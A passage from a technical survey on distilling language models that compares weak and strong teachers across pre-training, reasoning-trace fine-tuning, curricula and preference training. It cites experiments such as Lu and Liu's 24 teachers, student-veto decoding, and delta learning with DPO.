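A large teacher can also leave less computation for training the student. A model uses about three times as much computation to learn from a token as to compute probabilities for it. If a 1-billion-parameter model needs 1 unit of computation to compute probabilities for a token, training a student of that size takes about 6 units per token with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 33 with a 30-billion-parameter one. With the same total computation, the student could train on 5.5 times as many tokens with the smaller teacher. A developer who compares teachers using equal amounts of computation is therefore also comparing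 different training lengths.

### One student and 24 teachers

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained teachers of four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on each of six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each of the 24 teachers then taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens.

The student learned from the teacher and from the real text at once. A mixing weight $\alpha$ set the balance:

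$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary pre-training, at $\alpha = 1$ the student learns only from the teacher, and in between it learns from a blend of the actual next word and the teacher's predictions. For example, if the teacher gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 0.10, the student's target for it is 0.82 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.28 at $\alpha = 0.8$. A low $\alpha$ therefore limits the effect of a poor teacher on the student.

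Lu and Liu tried six weights for each teacher and reported the best result. Gains mostly rose with the teacher's size and training, but leveled off or reversed among the strongest teachers. Even a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, weaker than the student in every respect, raised the student's accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 1.3%. The table shows the results for teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, as percentage improvements over ordinary pre-training.

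| Teacher | Predicting text like the training data | Predicting other text | Accuracy on 15 multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 3.8 billion | 4.3 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 billion | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

On the multiple-choice tests, the teacher of the student's own size comes first and the 8-billion-parameter teacher comes third, but on text like the training data, both larger teachers beat the 1.7-billion-parameter one. A developer who chose a teacher by its effect on the training loss would therefore choose differently from one who used the tests.

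The first column fits the formula of Busbridge and colleagues fairly well. When the student learned mostly from the teacher, its gain on familiar text depended almost entirely on the teacher's loss, whatever the teacher's size. On other text, teachers with the same loss but different sizes had different effects, so the formula may miss something that matters for later use.

The reversal on the multiple-choice tests is small in absolute terms. The gains are relative to an average accuracy of about 40%, so the difference between 4.3% and 2.8% is about 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also chose the best weight separately for each kind of test. When they chose one weight per teacher for all tests, the gains from the three larger teachers became 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%. With no real text in the mixture, the gains were 3.6%, 2.1% and 1.2%. The order is fairly consistent, but these scores are noisy.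 As the 8-billion-parameter teacher's training increased from 30 to 50 to 80 billion tokens, its student's gain fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, then rose to 3.9%.

The student's size also seems to matter. In another set of experiments, every teacher and student trained on 50 billion tokens. On the multiple-choice tests, the students with 0.7 and 1.7 billion parameters did best with the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, while those with 3.8 and 8 billion did best with the 8-billion-parameter teacher. The capacity view predicts this pattern, though most of the differences are tiny.

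### Why mixing matters

Lu and Liu examined what a student gains from a teacher by checking, for each token, whether the teacher and an ordinarily trained student ranked the correct token among their ten most probable. Distillation improved the student's predictions by 30% to 40% on the 2% to 5% of tokens where only the teacher ranked it in the top ten. On a similar share of tokens, only the ordinarily trained student did, and distillation made predictions 55% to 65% worse. Real text limits this harm by keeping the correct token in the student's target.

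The best weight $\alpha$ was low for weak teachers and higher for strong ones. The weakest teacher made the student's predictions of familiar text 2.9% worse at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 68.7% worse at $\alpha = 1$. An experiment that uses one high weight for every teacher will therefore exaggerate the advantage of strong teachers.

For the largest teachers, the best weight rose and then fell as the teachers trained on more text. Lu and Liu take this as further evidence that a teacher can become too strong for its student. But they chose these weights from noisy scores, so the fall is only weak evidence.

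### When the student trains for longer

In an additional experiment that bears more directly on training length, Lu and Liu trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student on 300 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, using teachers that had also trained on 300 billion. The student's accuracy gains were 1.0% with the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, 3.4% with the 3.8-billion one and 3.1% with the 8-billion one. The 1.7-billion teacher, which had come first after the shorter run, was now well behind both larger ones.

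Lu and Liu present this as support for their main findings, since the 3.8-billion teacher still beat the 8-billion one. But that lead is only 0.3%, and the change in the order of the other teachers is much larger, which suggests that some of the original reversal came from stopping early. Longer training may not be the only cause of the change, however, because the longer run used only $\alpha = 0.2$. The student therefore relied less on its teacher, which may have reduced any harm from the stronger ones.

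Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler test of the same question. The team trained a student with either a small or a large teacher, for several training lengths, and plotted the relative difference in perplexity. The small teacher produced the better student in short runs, but the large one did when training was longer. The report's brief description omits the model sizes, so a developer can't use it to work out how long to train before the larger teacher becomes the better choice.

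The team suspects that a worse teacher regularizes the student, keeping it from fitting its training data too closely, and that in short runs this outweighs the benefit of a better teacher's predictions. Lu and Liu's results count against a general form of this explanation. A simple regularizer such as label smoothing, which spreads a little probability over all tokens, should help most where a model is overconfident, but distillation helped most on tokens where the ordinary student was very uncertain. Regularization could still explain the difference between two teachers, but a more direct explanation, based on the formula, is that a student with little training can't yet imitate the stronger teacher well.

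The best teacher for an image classifier also depends on the length of training. *Equally Critical* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that students trained for a small, fixed number of steps did best with teachers of middling accuracy, but with longer training, more accurate teachers generally produced better students.

Longer training favors stronger teachers in all these results, but by different amounts. The formula predicts a slight shift, while Google DeepMind saw the order of its teachers reverse. Both can be true if the best teacher lay between the two that the team compared, since a slight shift could then change which one was closer to it. Training length therefore explains part of the gap, but nobody has trained a small student for long enough, with enough teachers, to show that the rest disappears.

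### What this means for training an assistant

Fine-tuning runs are far shorter than any of these. If the 100,000 answers that Xu and colleagues used for each chat student averaged 500 tokens, they would total 50 million tokens, a thousandth of what Lu and Liu's student was trained on. This difference alone does not show that a small assistant should nearly always have a weak teacher.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the student in a fine-tuning run is already pre-trained. It may need only a few examples to learn a format or a tone, so the number of fine-tuning tokens isn't comparable to $D_S$ in the formula. Also, real text can correct a weak teacher's mistakes in pre-training, but in fine-tuning the teacher's answer is usually the target, so the student learns the mistakes too. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for teacher-written text, but they didn't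 test this.

Developers' choices are also evidence against the idea that longer training favors stronger teachers. In *Ministral 3*, the weaker teacher's advantage in pre-training didn't carry over to post-training, which is normally much shorter. That advantage may have come partly from a good fit between teacher and student, because the Ministral models start out as pruned versions of the weaker teacher. Google DeepMind also used a large instruction-tuned teacher in Gemma 3's post-training.

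Limits on a teacher's usefulness may still appear after pre-training. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an "effective-teacher cap" in post-training and compares it to the leveling off that Lu and Liu found.

The closest evidence from fine-tuning is Luo and colleagues' experiment with long reasoning traces, in which more data helped a 14-billion-parameter student recover but not the two smallest students. This suggests that the 14-billion-parameter student had trained too little, while the smallest two were limited by their size. The experiment used only one teacher, so it can't show whether longer training changes which teacher is best.

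A direct test would fine-tune one small base model on answers from a weak and a strong teacher, using 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million prompts. For each number of prompts, both students should get the same number of updates, since unequal updates made the earlier comparison of mixed and unmixed data misleading. If the strong teacher's student started behind and then overtook the other, training length would be the better explanation. If it stayed behind by the same amount, size or a poor fit would be more likely. Until someone runs this test, a developer who compares teachers on a small sample should repeat the comparison at close to the full training length, because the best teacher in a short trial may not be the best for the full run.

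## Whether a strong teacher can be made easier to learn from

When a small student learns poorly from a strong teacher, a developer may be able to adapt the teacher's outputs to the student instead of choosing a weaker teacher. Researchers have tried training the teacher to write for its student, letting the student edit the teacher's text, and using each teacher only for problems of suitable difficulty. Most of these methods raise scores, but it is hard to tell whether a better fit is the reason, because they often also make the training answers shorter or more accurate.

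### Training the teacher to suit the student

The simplest way to adapt a teacher is to reverse distillation and train it to imitate its student. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TeacherGRPO* with two Qwen2.5 assistants, a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student, on questions about dates. After 40 steps of imitation, the teacher produced a student that scored 38.5%, up from 30.2%. But after 80 steps, the teacher had picked up the student's mistakes as well as its style. Its own accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 43.8%, and its student scored only 29.0%.

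The group's own method uses reinforcement learning instead. The teacher writes four answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. The reward is

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{fit}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{length}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{correct}}$$

$R_{\text{fit}}$ is higher when the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's on text the teacher wrote. At first it counts only the 30% of tokens on which the two models disagree most, then it gradually includes the rest. $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalizes long answers, but it penalizes a step less when the models' combined entropy (a measure of uncertainty) at its first word is high, because such steps are more likely to be real decisions. The penalty for a 40-token step is 0.20 if that entropy is 0 and about 0.11 if it is 4.

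The student averaged 39.2% on four tests of dates, science and commonsense with the ordinary teacher, and 45.5% with the adapted teacher. The teacher's own average also rose, from 67.9% to 69.4%, but the individual tests make it unlikely that this was the main reason the student improved. On the science test, the teacher got slightly worse (81.7% to 81.2%) and its student still gained 4.5 points. On the dates test, the teacher gained 0.6 points and the student gained 11.2. StrategyQA was the only test on which both gained the same amount, 4.8 points.

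A correctness reward could still improve a teacher in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. The best evidence on this comes from runs in which the group removed one part of the reward. These are the student's averages on the date and science tests, in percent:

| How the student learned | Ordinary teacher | Full reward | Without fit | Without length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 34.9 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
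| Teacher's written answers | 35.5 | 40.1 | 37.3 | 35.4 |
| Student's own stored answers | 31.3 | 37.4 | 36.4 | 37.9 |

Without the fit reward, about 40% to 85% of the gain remained. When the student learned from written answers, removing the length penalty eliminated the gain, so the adapted teacher may have helped there mostly by being brief. The group never trained a teacher on correctness alone, which would have shown how much rewarding correctness contributes.

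The rise from 39.2% to 45.5% is also weak evidence about the teacher's writing, because in that experiment Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the training text and the adapted teacher supplied only its probabilities. When the adapted teacher wrote the text itself, the student's average rose from 37.4% to 41.1%. The paper reports an average gain of 7.4 points across the three ways of learning, but its own results give 4.9. Some of the 11.2-point gain on dates could also be due to chance, since the published percentages fit a test of just 169 questions, which implies a standard error of about 5 points.

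Lei and colleagues compared their method with using an intermediate teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. Students of the adapted teacher did better in all three settings, by 0.8 to 4.6 points on the same two tests. This supports adapting a teacher over adding a weaker one, but the strong teacher here had only 3 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the method works with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and the same student. On competition mathematics, where small students have had the most trouble learning from strong teachers, the gains were 0.6 to 2.5 points, and a teacher that had simply imitated the student did better in one of the three settings.

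In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI went further by giving its teachers the correct answer along with each problem, so they didn't have to solve anything. It rewarded them according to how much their explanations helped the student. These teachers had 7 billion parameters and could explain problems they couldn't have solved. If explaining and solving are separate skills, a developer who already has the answers may not need a strong teacher.

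### Letting the student edit the text

Adapting a teacher means training it, which a developer can't do with most proprietary models. The developer can instead leave the teacher unchanged and change what it writes. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes the goal as traces that are correct and "reachable", meaning the student could plausibly have written each step.

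*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) describes a method that lets the student replace teacher tokens it finds too unlikely. The teacher proposes each token, which stays if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student draws a token of its own, and the teacher continues from there. For example, if the teacher proposes "Alternatively" and the student gives it a probability of 0.4%, the student might write "So" instead, and the teacher then has to continue the solution from "So". The method generates up to 16 solutions to each problem and keeps a correct one. For problems that the two models can't solve together, it keeps only the first 128 tokens.

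The experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 1,000 difficult problems, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The table compares this method with several others on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. "Improbable tokens" are those the student gave a probability below 1%.

| Source of the training text | Complete solutions | Improbable tokens | Average of four tests | Average without GPQA |
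|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 25.95 | 26.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 6.70% | 20.64 | 23.22 |
| The 7-billion teacher | 234 | 2.98% | 20.34 | 23.02 |
| The student | 122 | 0.00% | 25.80 | 27.08 |
| Student proposes, teacher can veto | 184 | 0.72% | 20.88 | 26.45 |
| Teacher proposes, student can veto | 180 | 0.09% | 27.21 | 27.36 |

Letting the student veto tokens gave the best result, even though it replaced fewer than one in 150. The amount of text doesn't explain this, because 234 solutions from the 7-billion-parameter teacher did as much harm as 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1. The extra computation doesn't explain it either. The group matched the method's computation by having the student attempt each problem 203 times by itself, and training on those solutions still left the student slightly below where it started.

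GPQA distorts the comparison, however. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, yet the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 12.88%. It must have left many questions unanswered. Kim and colleagues confirm this for the student in the fifth row, which scored 4.17% because it often ran out of tokens. Without GPQA, the new method's lead over raw traces shrinks from 6.6 points to 4.1, and its lead over the student's own solutions from 1.4 to 0.3. So part of the new method's benefit is that the student still finishes its answers. The gain over no training is also tiny, at four problems on the 500-problem mathematics test.

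A revised version of the method, Interleaved-Policy Distillation, has stronger results. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's average on seven benchmarks from 24.55 to 29.72, according to the abstract in *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, a summary of the work. The revision also tests leaving improbable tokens in the text but excluding them from the loss, which should work just as well if those tokens do harm only because they influence training too strongly. It worked less well, and so did discarding the traces that contained them. The student apparently has to change the text while the teacher is still writing, so that the teacher's next step follows from something the student might say.

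Other evidence suggests that improbable words are not always bad for students. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that many of them are filler such as "hmm" and "wait", and proposes removing it to make a model harder to copy. This is almost the same edit as the student's veto, which is meant to make the teacher easier to learn from. Both edits could work if only larger students can use such words as cues to check their reasoning. The revised method's own analysis also showed that a token's effect depends on which model wrote it, as well as on how probable it is.

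Some methods edit larger pieces of text. In *Making Complex Reasoning Student-Friendly*, the teacher begins a solution, the student takes over once it is confident enough, and then the student rewrites the whole solution in its own style. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) draws tokens from a blend of the teacher's and student's probabilities, and finds that intermediate blends work better than text from either model alone.

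*TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answers but replaces its reasoning with new reasoning in the style of the student's model family. Compared with the teacher's own reasoning, this raised the student's scores on two programming tests, by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 points on MBPP+. The paper gives more weight to a much larger difference on HumanEval+ with answers from a second teacher, GPT-6.1-SOL. The student scored 59.15% when it learned from the family-style reasoning and 3.66% when it learned from another program's generic reasoning. The lower score is only six problems out of 164, and a student that does so badly has probably stopped producing usable code, so the smaller gains are a better measure of how much a familiar style helps.

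### Does edited text suit other students?

The edited traces did not help every small model, as they should have if the student's veto made the reasoning easier in general. Kim and colleagues gave the traces they had made with Qwen3-0.6B to six other students. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 39.29% to 34.84%, about as far as it fell with DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, but it rose to 41.80% with traces made using its own veto. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma student fell from 11.46% to 5.21%. These results fit the compatibility view well and the capacity view badly, since under the capacity view larger students should have had no trouble with text that a smaller one could follow.

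The group concludes that edited traces help only the student that edited them, but Phi-4-Mini was an exception. It improved from 18.66% to 21.48%, a larger gain than the 0.6-billion-parameter student made in the same experiments. The veto also doesn't help every student that uses it. The 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant improved only from 8.50% to 8.59%. Its own solutions are about a quarter as long as Qwen3's, so a teacher may have had little long reasoning in its style to build on. Repeating the procedure three times with the same student made it substantially worse.

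### Pairing teachers with problems

A teacher's answers may suit a student on some problems but not others, so a developer with two teachers can use answers from both. Orca was trained on a weaker teacher's answers and then on a stronger one's, while Mix Distillation, from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), blends easy and difficult answers in a fixed ratio. Neither method assigns problems to teachers by difficulty.

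*Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* ranks the training problems from easy to hard, either by the number of steps in an expert's solution or by the student's loss. It drops teachers that score too low on the task, then divides the ranked problems equally among the rest. The student begins with the easiest problems and the weakest teacher and finishes with the hardest problems and the strongest. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in percent, for Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 billion parameters, except on MATH, where the student has 3 billion.

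| Easy problems | Hard problems | Order | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker teacher | Weaker teacher | Mixed | 44.9 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| Stronger teacher | Stronger teacher | Mixed | 44.6 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 45.5 |
| Weaker teacher | Stronger teacher | Easy first | 48.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 48.8 |
| Stronger teacher | Weaker teacher | Easy first | 45.1 | 55.2 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
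| Stronger teacher | Weaker teacher | Hard first | 45.5 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 46.1 |

The first two rows are tied, so there was almost no capacity gap to repair. The curriculum still scored 1.6 to 3.7 points higher than either teacher alone on every test. The gain can't come from more correct answers, because the stronger teacher would have supplied at least as many if it had taught everything.

The last two rows both give the hard problems to the weaker teacher and differ only in order, so they don't test whether both parts of the curriculum are necessary. The paper has no run that keeps the successful pairing but presents the hard problems first or shuffles the order. The benefit could therefore come from the pairing or from using the strong teacher only at the end. The difference matters in practice because a developer can pair teachers with problems in any dataset but can't always control the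 order of training.

The explanation for the pairing is also less well supported than its results. In a preliminary experiment, the group trained the 0.5-billion-parameter student on only the easiest or only the hardest fifth of GSM8K. The 3-billion-parameter teacher was best for easy problems (44.0%, against 43.2% for the 7-billion-parameter teacher), and the 7-billion-parameter teacher was best for hard ones (42.4% against 42.0%). Both leads are about the size of the variation between runs in the main experiment or smaller.

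The curriculum didn't help on-policy distillation and may have made it worse. The group's explanation is that the student's own text already suits it, while changing teachers partway through changes which tokens count as good.

### Which problems have something to teach?

A problem's difficulty doesn't show whether this teacher can help this student with it. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, measure that directly by having both models attempt every training problem eight times. Here are four invented problems:

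| Problem | Teacher's correct attempts | Student's correct attempts | What the student can learn | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | A solution it hasn't found | Forward KL |
| 2 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | To avoid its usual mistakes | Reverse KL |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Probably nothing | Skip |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Probably nothing | Skip |

A teacher that solves three of these four problems is useful for two of them. On problem 1, the student needs words it almost never writes. Reverse KL is poor at teaching these, so the method uses forward KL. On problem 2, the student already has a solution but needs to make fewer errors, so the method uses reverse KL, which lowers the probability of choices the teacher rejects.

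Eight attempts give only a rough classification. A student that solves a problem one time in five will fail all eight attempts about 17% of the time, so some apparent gaps in knowledge are bad luck. The student's lead on problem 3 could easily be luck as well.

The method also trains on only some positions in each answer. For problems like the first, it keeps the 20% of positions with the most disagreement, and of those only the ones where the teacher gives over 90% of its probability to six tokens. Under the student's veto, strong disagreement was instead a reason to remove a token. The methods may not conflict, because in on-policy distillation the student writes the surrounding text and the teacher offers several good continuations instead of a single unfamiliar word.

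The group tested this on mathematics with Qwen3 students and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives average percent accuracy on eight tests. "Plain" means reverse KL on every problem.

| Student | No teacher, reinforcement learning | Original teacher, plain | Improved teacher, plain | Improved teacher, useful problems only | Improved teacher, full method |
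|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.0 | 19.6 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 28.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.5 | 29.2 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 billion | 51.6 | 36.1 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 54.3 |

Every student did far better with the stronger teacher, with or without the new method. The 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 7.4 points from the switch, and the 4-billion-parameter student gained 16.2. Small students seem to absorb less of a teacher's improvement, which is a much milder problem than being harmed by it. The teachers were the same size and from the same family, so this may be about the easiest kind of improvement for a student to follow.

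Skipping the "useless" problems, with no other change to the method, made students worse. But it also shortened training. The 4-billion-parameter student received 27 updates instead of 118, so the drop may come from too little training rather than from the missing problems. With the same reduced set and the same number of updates, the full method scored 6.6 points higher for that student. Most of that gain came from choosing the KL direction for each kind of problem. This is a large effect for such a change, and it needs repeating because Chen and colleagues ran most experiments only once.

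He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly separate skills a small model lacks from skills it has only partly mastered. They use supervised fine-tuning for the first and reinforcement learning for the second, and rewrite the teacher's traces for the hardest problems. The last table gives some support to that use of reinforcement learning, which brought all three students to within 3 points of the best result without any teacher.

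### Adapting instruction data

Most of these methods need a way to check whether an answer is right, whether to reward the teacher, discard failed solutions or count successes, so they have been tested mainly on mathematics, science, code and multiple-choice questions. A reward model could judge answers to ordinary requests instead, but it would introduce its own biases.

*Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2024), an older method for generating instruction data, avoids the problem by measuring learning directly. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, writes both the instructions and the answers. The researchers train the student briefly on one example, then measure how much its loss changes on a separate set of instructions. They pair helpful examples with unhelpful ones and train the teacher on these preference pairs to write more of the helpful kind. Students of the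 adapted teacher did better on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench than students of the original teacher or students trained on data from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

Four much larger students also improved when the group trained them on data from a teacher that had adapted to a 1.1-billion-parameter student. That counts against the idea that training data must fit one particular student. The result probably differs from that for the edited reasoning traces because a teacher that learns to write more useful instructions and answers can help many students, while a student's vetoes of single words mostly reflect its own habits. LLM judges scored both tests, so the teacher may also have learned a style that judges like. Still, a developer with several small assistants could reasonably try sharing an adapted teacher's data among them, but should expect to generate edited traces separately for each one.

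## Preference training with weak and strong teachers

A teacher can guide a small student without writing answers for it to copy. In preference training, the student learns from a comparison between two answers, and the teacher may have written both, one or neither. This may avoid the difficulty small students have with copying.

### Learning from a pair of answers

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the student $p_S$ with a frozen reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the student from before this stage. The loss for one pair is

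$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_S(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_S(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the student close to the reference. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

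At the start of training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 1. The difference is 4, and the loss falls to 0.51. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 6. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, DPO can work with a mediocre preferred answer, but it can also make a good answer less likely.

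*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of contrast between preferred and rejected answers using a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading ones, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the number hardly changed. The student learned from the pairs to add headings and went far beyond the number in either answer. Such extrapolation is useful only if the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in a desirable way.

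### What preference training changed in the teacher

The case for a strong teacher is that it has already learned what people prefer and can pass this on in more detail than a pair of answers can. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, use two copies of the teacher, one from before DPO and one from after. For each possible next token $v$, the signal is

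$$A(v) = \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}$$

The student writes an answer, and training shifts its probability towards tokens with a high $A$. An SFT loss on the preferred answers keeps the student from drifting too far. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and DPO raised the teacher's probability of opening with "Fill" from 0.10 to 0.20 but left "Descaling" at 0.60. Ordinary distillation would pull the student mostly towards "Descaling". $A$ is positive for "Fill" and zero for "Descaling", so it leaves out habits the teacher had before DPO.

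The group trained four students on about 7,000 preference pairs. The table gives their conversation scores on MT-Bench, out of 10. The last column is for students that first learned to match the preference-trained teacher's probabilities on both answers in each pair.

| Student | Teacher | Before | DPO | Advantage-guided | Matching first, then advantage-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3, 0.5 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
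| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| Danube2, 1.8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.12 | 4.40 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.53 | 5.08 |

DPO alone had almost no effect, while the full method helped every student. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the smallest student's gain of 0.21 could be due to chance. The other students' gains are more convincing. Gao and colleagues attribute DPO's weak results to small models' limited capacity, but that doesn't explain why the 7-billion-parameter student gained only 0.03 from it. On a second dataset, however, this student gained the most from DPO, at 0.25.

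The group also removed the "before" copy and had students imitate the preference-trained teacher on their own text. These students won 31.6% of comparisons against students trained with the full signal at 0.5 billion parameters, 36.6% at 1.8 billion and 46.2% at 7 billion. Students therefore did better when they learned what had changed in the teacher than when they imitated it directly. The advantage seems larger for small students, though the largest student also had a different teacher.

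The text on which the teacher gave its signal also mattered. For the 1.8-billion-parameter student, using the teacher's answers or the dataset's preferred answers cut the win rate to about 30%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the usual weakness of off-policy text. But the dataset's rejected answers, which the student hadn't written either, worked almost as well as the student's own (49.1%). Perhaps a teacher has more to correct in a flawed answer.

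None of these experiments varied the teacher's size for a given student. They show that a teacher 14 times the student's size can help, but not whether a smaller teacher would have helped more.

### A teacher that ranks the student's answers

*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the teacher's size. In Preference-Aligned Distillation, the student writes four answers to each prompt and the teacher scores them. Each score combines the teacher's average log-probability for the answer with the probability that the teacher picks it when shown all four as a multiple-choice question. The multiple-choice probability has most of the weight, so the teacher acts mainly as a judge.

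This method converts the teacher's scores into a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings, and the student learns to match those probabilities. An ordinary preference pair records only which answer won, but these probabilities also show by how much. If the teacher gives one answer a 52% chance of being better, the student learns that the two are nearly tied, while at 95% it learns a strong preference.

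The main student was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 assistant. The table compares two teachers from the same family, each used with DPO on its rankings and with the new method. Scores are win rates in percent, and those on AlpacaEval 2 are length-controlled.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, new method | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 39.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
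| 9 billion | 43.8 | 49.6 | 57.4 | 60.0 |
| 27 billion | 51.9 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 69.9 |

The larger teacher was better in all four comparisons, by 6 to 10 points. The same student had also done slightly better with the larger teacher in Xu and colleagues' experiment with written answers, so this doesn't show that ranking removes a gap. Repeating the test with a student that had done better with the smaller teacher would be more informative.

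The teacher's family seems to matter less when the student writes the answers and the teacher ranks them. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student went from 27.8% to 33.6% on AlpacaEval with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, and to 52.0% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. That 18.4-point gap between teachers of almost equal size goes against the usual advice to choose a teacher from the student's own family. Some of the gap may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style, since a teacher can pass on a style through its rankings.

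### Two weak models instead of a strong one

Geng and colleagues argue that preference training may not need a strong teacher. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that builds its preference pairs from the answers of models with up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scores those answers, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student but replaced the answering models and GPT-4o with two small models from one family. They always treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one, without having a judge check it.

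| Source of the pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 |

Training on the best preference pairs from weak models matched the original recipe, but it also made the student easier to trick into unsafe answers. Even a model that scored 11 points below the student could improve it. Assuming that the larger model gave the better answer is cruder than asking a judge, but it agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs.

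The group then trained the same student on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 assistants, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The student improved as the quality gap between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further added little. But with SFT, students kept improving as the teacher got stronger, and only teachers stronger than the student helped.

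Training made the student worse in two pairings, both of which preferred the 72-billion-parameter teacher's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter teacher. During training, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behavior, because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own. If so, a developer with a very strong teacher should pair its answers with clearly worse ones.

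### Why two poor teachers can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a list of $d$ weights, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the correct ones. Training pushes the student towards the labels of the better teacher, $c$, and away from those of the worse teacher, $r$. When the teachers give an input the same label, the two pushes cancel, so the mistakes they share do no harm. The student, with starting value $\alpha_0$, improves if

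$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{noise}$$

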